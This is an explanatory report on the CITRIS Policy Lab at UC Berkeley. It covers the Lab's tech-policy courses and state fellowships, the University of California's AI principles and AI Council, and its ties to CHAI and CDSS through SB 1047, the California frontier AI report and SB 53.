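The students also got months of coaching from three outside groups that CITRIS describes as advocacy organizations: the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, Omidyar Network and TechEquity. Crittenden said the course had paid attention to the technology industry's lobbying strategies, but CITRIS lists no technology company among the coaches. The students therefore learned about the legislature mainly from people who want stricter rules.

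CITRIS had expected to repeat the short course in autumn 2026 but instead advertised what seems to be a longer one, Engineering Responsible Systems, led by Crittenden and Harris for up to 30 students. CITRIS's *Apply now* notice from July 2026 describes seminars on how companies build moderation systems, how engineers evaluate AI models and how rules differ between countries. Students also study how aviation manages safety, and may design a way of certifying high-risk AI systems as an assignment. The course number, EECS 290, is from Berkeley's electrical engineering and computer sciences department, and the notice doesn't mention the other three campuses.

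The Lab's other new activity is the CITRIS Responsible Technology Fellows program, which places undergraduate and graduate students in the California Department of Technology and other state departments. In its *Apply now* notice from October 2025, CITRIS offered the first fellows $25 an hour, or roughly $5,000 in total, for about ten hours of mostly remote work a week from January to May 2026. The state's chief technology innovation officer, Vera Zakem, said in December 2025 that departments would take 20 fellows.

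The students worked on data services, cybersecurity, digital identity and responsible AI. They presented the results in Sacramento on May 21, 2026, and mentors in the departments praised their contributions, according to CITRIS's *Shaping California's Digital Future* (2026). Mentors have little reason to be critical at a closing showcase, so a better sign is that CITRIS opened applications for a 2026–27 program in October. The program's funding is less certain, since the original money came from the governor's budget several years earlier and Crittenden said in May that CITRIS hoped to secure more.

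### From Berkeley toward Sacramento

Judging by CITRIS's news posts, the Lab's public work seems to have moved toward state government. Of the seven policy items CITRIS posted between January and late November 2026, four were about the new courses or the state fellowships. The other three were a retrospective on the AI Policy Hub, a call for research proposals and a set of AI predictions from CITRIS researchers. CITRIS did not announce a new program with the Goldman School or BCLT in any of the seven.

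This is more a change of emphasis than a new direction. The Lab's founders built the California Report Card with Newsom's office in 2014, and the state money for the fellowships dates from before Nonnecke left. Nonnecke joined the board of the state's privacy agency in early 2025, while still director. But the Lab now has a regular program in Sacramento and few, if any, with other Berkeley centers.

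The policy and law schools used to help run the Lab's programs, but now they mostly provide speakers and students. In December 2025 the Lab held its own symposium, where Sonia Katyal of the law school and Farid discussed how to hold AI systems accountable, according to CITRIS's *Shaping the future of tech policy*. Michel and Zakem spoke there for the state. A Goldman School student and a statistics student from CDSS were among the students in the first short course.

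## How is the Lab connected to the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the computing college?

The Lab's closest work with CHAI was on the University of California's own use of AI. In 2020 and 2021, Nonnecke and CHAI's director, Stuart Russell, helped lead the working group that wrote the university's AI principles. The two centers also had several smaller ties, but apparently no joint research program.

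The Lab's connection to CDSS is weaker. The college's dean, Jennifer Chayes, co-led a 2025 report that influenced California's law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Three people from the Lab reviewed a draft of the report.

### The university's working group

Michael Drake, then president of the University of California, and his predecessor, Janet Napolitano, formed the Presidential Working Group on Artificial Intelligence in August 2020. Nonnecke and Russell chaired it with Alexander Bustamante, the university's chief compliance and audit officer. Its 32 members came from all ten campuses and the central administration and met monthly for a year.

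Drake wanted advice on how the university should use AI in services such as hospitals, hiring and campus policing. The group did not cover academic research on AI. Its work was therefore much closer to the Lab's usual subjects than to CHAI's, even though Russell was a co-chair. The organizers also hoped to influence others. Announcing the group, Karen Altridge of the university's news office noted that the university was California's third-largest employer, so its guidelines could affect standards in business and government.

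The members began by finding out what the university already did. They interviewed dozens of experts and staff and surveyed the chief information and technology officers. Officers replied from seven of the ten campuses, two of the university's health systems and the president's office. They worried most about bias and discrimination. They especially wanted more checks at the time of purchase, because the university buys most of its AI tools from outside companies, according to the final report published that October (University of California, 2021).

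Four subcommittees then looked at the areas where the group thought AI posed the greatest risk to people's rights:

| Subcommittee | Uses of AI it studied | Members from CITRIS and its Berkeley partners |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Reading X-rays, scheduling visits, predicting patients' health risks | Jessica Newman of CLTC (co-chair); Sonia Katyal of the law school; Ken Goldberg of CITRIS |
| Human resources | Recruitment, workflows, pay equity | Alexa Koenig of the law school's Human Rights Center (co-chair); Mark Nitzberg, CHAI's executive director |
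| Policing | Facial recognition, license plate readers, social media | Hany Farid of the School of Information (co-chair); Deirdre Mulligan of the School of Information and BCLT |
| Student experience | Admissions, advising, mental health, grading and exam monitoring | Camille Crittenden of CITRIS (co-chair); Caroline Jeanmaire, CHAI's director of strategic research and partnerships |

Berkeley was heavily overrepresented. Twelve of the 32 members worked there, including Crittenden, and each subcommittee had at least one co-chair from Berkeley. Three members (Russell, Nitzberg and Jeanmaire) were from CHAI, and nobody represented the Goldman School.

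The Lab also did much of the writing. The University of California credits Nonnecke with leading the writing and design of the report, helped by two of the Lab's research assistants, Shalin Brahmbhatt and Gurbir Singh. The Lab seems to have drafted more of this report than any other center did, whereas it supplied only one of several authors for the risk-management documents with CLTC. The contributions of CHAI's three members are less clear because the report doesn't credit individual passages.

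### What the group recommended

The group proposed eight principles for the university's use of AI:

- **Appropriateness:** weigh the benefits and risks, and the needs of the people affected, before deciding whether to use AI at all.
- **Transparency:** tell people when AI is in use, and give them a way to understand and challenge the results.
- **Accuracy, reliability and safety:** make sure a tool works for its intended purpose throughout its life.
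- **Fairness and non-discrimination:** check for bias, and have procedures to correct it.
- **Privacy and security:** design tools to protect people and their data.
- **Human values:** respect human dignity and civil and human rights.
- **Shared benefit and prosperity:** spread the benefits fairly.
- **Accountability:** hold the university responsible for the systems it develops and uses.

The group cited an inventory of at least 170 existing sets of AI principles, and most of its eight principles were familiar by 2021 and match themes it found in other lists. The main exception is appropriateness, which is also one of the more useful principles because it allows the university to decide that a task doesn't need AI.

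The subcommittees' examples show more clearly what the principles would require. During the pandemic, most campuses tried software that monitored students taking remote exams. Some tools used facial recognition, which can fail to recognize students of color, especially women. Others could flag harmless behavior connected with a disability as suspicious. Students also have a legal right to contest accusations of misconduct, but they can't do so effectively if neither they nor their instructor understands why the software flagged them. The student experience subcommittee suggested running the software on the student's own device and sending video to the university only after the software detected something suspicious.

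The health subcommittee gave an example of unintended bias in a widely used algorithm that estimated how ill patients were from how much their care had cost. Because spending on care differs between communities, the algorithm underserved Black patients. A buyer who checked only whether it predicted costs accurately could have missed the problem.

The group made four recommendations to turn the principles into practice:

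1. Build the principles into the university's purchasing and oversight, and train procurement officers to recognize AI risks.
2. Set up a council of faculty, staff and students on each campus, with representatives who meet regularly to coordinate.
3. Develop a shared method for assessing risk, with a thorough review for any tool that poses more than a moderate risk to people's rights.
4. List those higher-risk tools in public databases, including their purposes, their limits and how to contest a decision.

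The councils were the most important part of the plan. They would help decide what counted as more than moderate risk and what information the databases should hold, so the third and fourth recommendations would be hard to carry out without them. The group also asked staff to tell their council about any tool they adopted without a formal purchase. This became more important after 2022, when employees could start using a free chatbot without going through procurement.

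Drake adopted the recommendations on October 6, 2021, according to the university. CITRIS's *UC adopts recommendations for the responsible use of artificial intelligence* gives the date as October 18, which may be when the university announced the decision. Nonnecke told Carolyn McMillan of the university's news office that universities often bought AI tools case by case, with no systematic way to judge whether they were fair, accurate and reliable. Nonnecke hoped other universities would set up similar safeguards.

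### From the working group to the AI Council

In May 2022, Drake created the UC AI Council, a standing body, to help carry out the recommendations. According to the University of California, it had three subcommittees, on training, transparency and risk management. Its first results were mostly educational. Its *2023-2024 Annual Report* lists a central website and an introductory course, "AI 101", among its main achievements.

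Progress on the public databases has probably been slower. *AI Communities*, the University of California's current guide to its AI groups, still describes documenting tools that pose significant risks as something the Council "aims" to do. The second recommendation has had more visible results, since several campuses, including Merced, Santa Cruz and Los Angeles, have their own AI councils or committees.

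Sources disagree about Nonnecke's role in the Council. CITRIS Policy Lab's *UC AI Council* lists Nonnecke as co-chair with Bustamante, but the university lists Bustamante and Alex Bui, a medical informatics professor at UCLA. The Lab's page was probably out of date, since Apollonia Morrill of the university's news office called Nonnecke the Council's "former co-chair" in March 2024. Nonnecke seems to have held the post before Bui and given it up by then, a year or so before leaving Berkeley.

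The Berkeley research centers are now much less prominent. The University of California's *AI Council Roster* includes Crittenden, but not Nonnecke or anyone identified with CHAI, CLTC or BCLT. Most members are technology managers, lawyers, privacy officers, compliance staff and health specialists. This change is sensible, since applying principles to contracts calls for people who handle contracts rather than the researchers needed to write the principles. But it means the university no longer brings the Lab and CHAI together through this work.

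The university has since added an AI Executive Steering Committee with a much wider remit, including teaching, research partnerships, computing infrastructure and workforce development. James Milliken, the university's current president, sponsors it. The University of California's *AI Steering Committee Members* lists Crittenden and Goldberg, along with two other veterans of the 2020 working group, Cora Han of UC Health and Safiya Noble of UCLA. Again, no member represents CHAI, CLTC or BCLT. CITRIS has kept its place in the university's AI governance mainly through Crittenden, who now also runs the Lab.

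### Smaller ties with CHAI

Russell is also a principal investigator at CITRIS, the Lab's parent institute, and is affiliated with its robotics program. In April 2023, he gave a lecture in a series that CITRIS ran with the Berkeley AI Research Lab, according to CITRIS's *Research Exchange lectures explore the future of AI, from economics to copyright*. Two weeks later, he gave the opening keynote at the AI Policy Hub's first symposium. These events show that Russell and CITRIS were on good terms, but neither required CHAI and the Lab to plan anything together.

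At least one CHAI student, Micah Carroll, was a Hub fellow, joining the first group in 2022–23 to study how policymakers could use the latest research on recommender systems. Carroll had already written a paper with Russell and others on how these systems can shift users' preferences, and how engineers could estimate and penalize that effect. This work suited a policy fellowship because regulators need a way to detect manipulation before they can limit it. Carroll later joined OpenAI's safety team while on leave from the Berkeley doctorate, according to *Micah Carroll*, a profile from the AI safety training program MATS.

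The most substantial joint writing by people from the two centers was also about recommender systems. Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at CHAI, joined Nonnecke, the Center for Democracy and Technology and other scholars in a brief to the US Supreme Court in *Gonzalez v. Google*. The case was about whether websites' immunity under Section 230 covers their targeted recommendations.

Stray, Nonnecke and the others argued that a platform's liability should depend on whether it contributed to harm, not on which type of algorithm it used. They reasoned that companies would have less incentive to try new algorithms, including safer ones, if the law treated some as riskier than others. Russell (2023) reports in *Progress Report*, CHAI's review of its year, that participants cited the brief during oral argument. The justices sent the case back to a lower court without deciding how Section 230 applied,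 so the outcome does not support Russell's suggestion that the Court came to agree that holding platforms liable for their users' speech was the wrong approach.

The same review gives little sign of a larger partnership. CHAI's student researchers published 32 papers that year, and the center held a government-funded workshop on provably safe AI for 51 people. The Lab appears only through Nonnecke's work on the brief. The review also lists Carroll's fellowship, but as a student's achievement rather than a CHAI program. The review covers only one year, but both centers were busy with AI policy that year, and Nonnecke and Russell already knew each other well.

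### Different priorities

CHAI and the Lab both want AI to benefit people, but they start from different problems. CHAI's researchers want to be able to prove that a system will behave safely, including in situations its designers didn't expect. Russell illustrates the need for such proof with the board game Go. CHAI researchers used a simple strategy to beat programs that play better than any human, and Russell says the same strategy wouldn't fool a person. A system that good can still have a basic weakness, so ordinary testing may not be enough for systems that control something important.

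Russell's larger concern is that people could lose control of machines more capable than themselves. The Lab works mostly on nearer-term issues, and AI is only one part of its agenda. The working group's report, for example, is about biased hiring tools and unexplained grades, not the control of highly advanced AI.

Nonnecke co-wrote guidance on catastrophic risks with CLTC researchers, and CHAI has studied harms from the recommender systems that companies already use. The Lab's and CHAI's interests overlap most when a present-day system is hard to understand or control.

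California's SB 1047 could have exposed a disagreement between them. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024 to require companies to test their largest AI models for dangerous capabilities, according to TIME. Russell strongly supported it. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Russell signed the letter as director of CHAI, which tied the center to that position more closely than signing as a Berkeley professor would have.

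In the letter, the four professors mainly argued that the bill's requirements were small compared with the risks. It would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and companies would have assessed their own risks without needing a license. The professors also rejected the claim that startups would leave California, because the bill covered any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based. This was a good answer to the worry about companies moving away, but a weaker one to critics who thought the rules themselves would slow research.

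Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, after a debate that, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024), divided AI researchers as well as companies and policymakers. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

The Lab doesn't seem to have taken a public position on SB 1047, so there is no documented dispute with CHAI. Nonnecke's views may have been close to Russell's. In 2023, Nonnecke co-wrote the brief that asked lawmakers to require testing and penalize companies that didn't comply. Russell has continued to support state legislation, including SB 813, another California AI bill, in an open letter from Hinton, Bengio and colleagues.

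### CDSS and the California report on frontier AI

The veto led to the most important link between the Lab and CDSS. In September 2024, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to propose "workable guardrails" based on evidence about what the models could do. According to a press release from Wiener, Chayes led the group with Fei-Fei Li of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment.

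The group published a draft in March 2025. CITRIS's *Policy Lab affiliates review state's AI working report* names Nonnecke, Newman and David Evan Harris among the draft's initial reviewers. Its headline describes both Newman, who belonged to CLTC, and Harris, a scholar affiliated with the Lab, as Lab affiliates. Reviewers don't control a draft's text or necessarily agree with it, and CITRIS doesn't specify what the three suggested or whether the draft was changed in response.

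The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out on June 17. Its authors wrote in their own capacity, so the report is not a statement of CDSS policy even though the college's dean co-led it. They did not endorse a particular bill. Their main recommendations were:

- more transparency from developers about how they build and test their models
- legal protection for employees who report dangers
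- evaluation of models by outside experts
- a system for reporting harmful incidents after a model's release
- carefully chosen thresholds for deciding which developers the rules cover

The last point addressed a problem similar to the one Newsom had raised. A fixed threshold such as training cost is easy to apply but can become outdated as models get cheaper to build. The authors recommended judging thresholds against several criteria and revising or replacing them when necessary.

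Wiener used the report to build support for a new bill, SB 53, and supporters said specific parts of the bill followed the report's advice. In an August 2025 letter, the advocacy group Encode (2025) praised a provision that would let the state's attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" using the same factors as the report. The attorney general could include only well-resourced developers at the frontier of AI, and would have to ask the legislature for a new law to cover anyone else. The final law instead has the California Department of Technology regularly recommend updates to the definition.

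Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. All three provisions match the report's recommendations, but they didn't necessarily all come from it. SB 1047 already had whistleblower protections, which Russell and the other professors had singled out for praise in 2024. The report probably had more influence on the bill's emphasis on transparency, and it gave Wiener an answer to lawmakers who thought SB 1047 had gone too far.

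The Lab had only a small part in that influence, through its three reviewers. The report also didn't lead to a lasting program between the Lab and CDSS, and their contact since then has mostly been through events and teaching. During Tech Policy Week, which the Lab co-hosted in October 2025, CDSS co-sponsored a talk by Russell on how technical work and regulation could keep AI under human control, according to the event listing, UC Berkeley Tech Policy Week's *AI*. The Lab's newest graduate course also has a course number from one of the college's departments.
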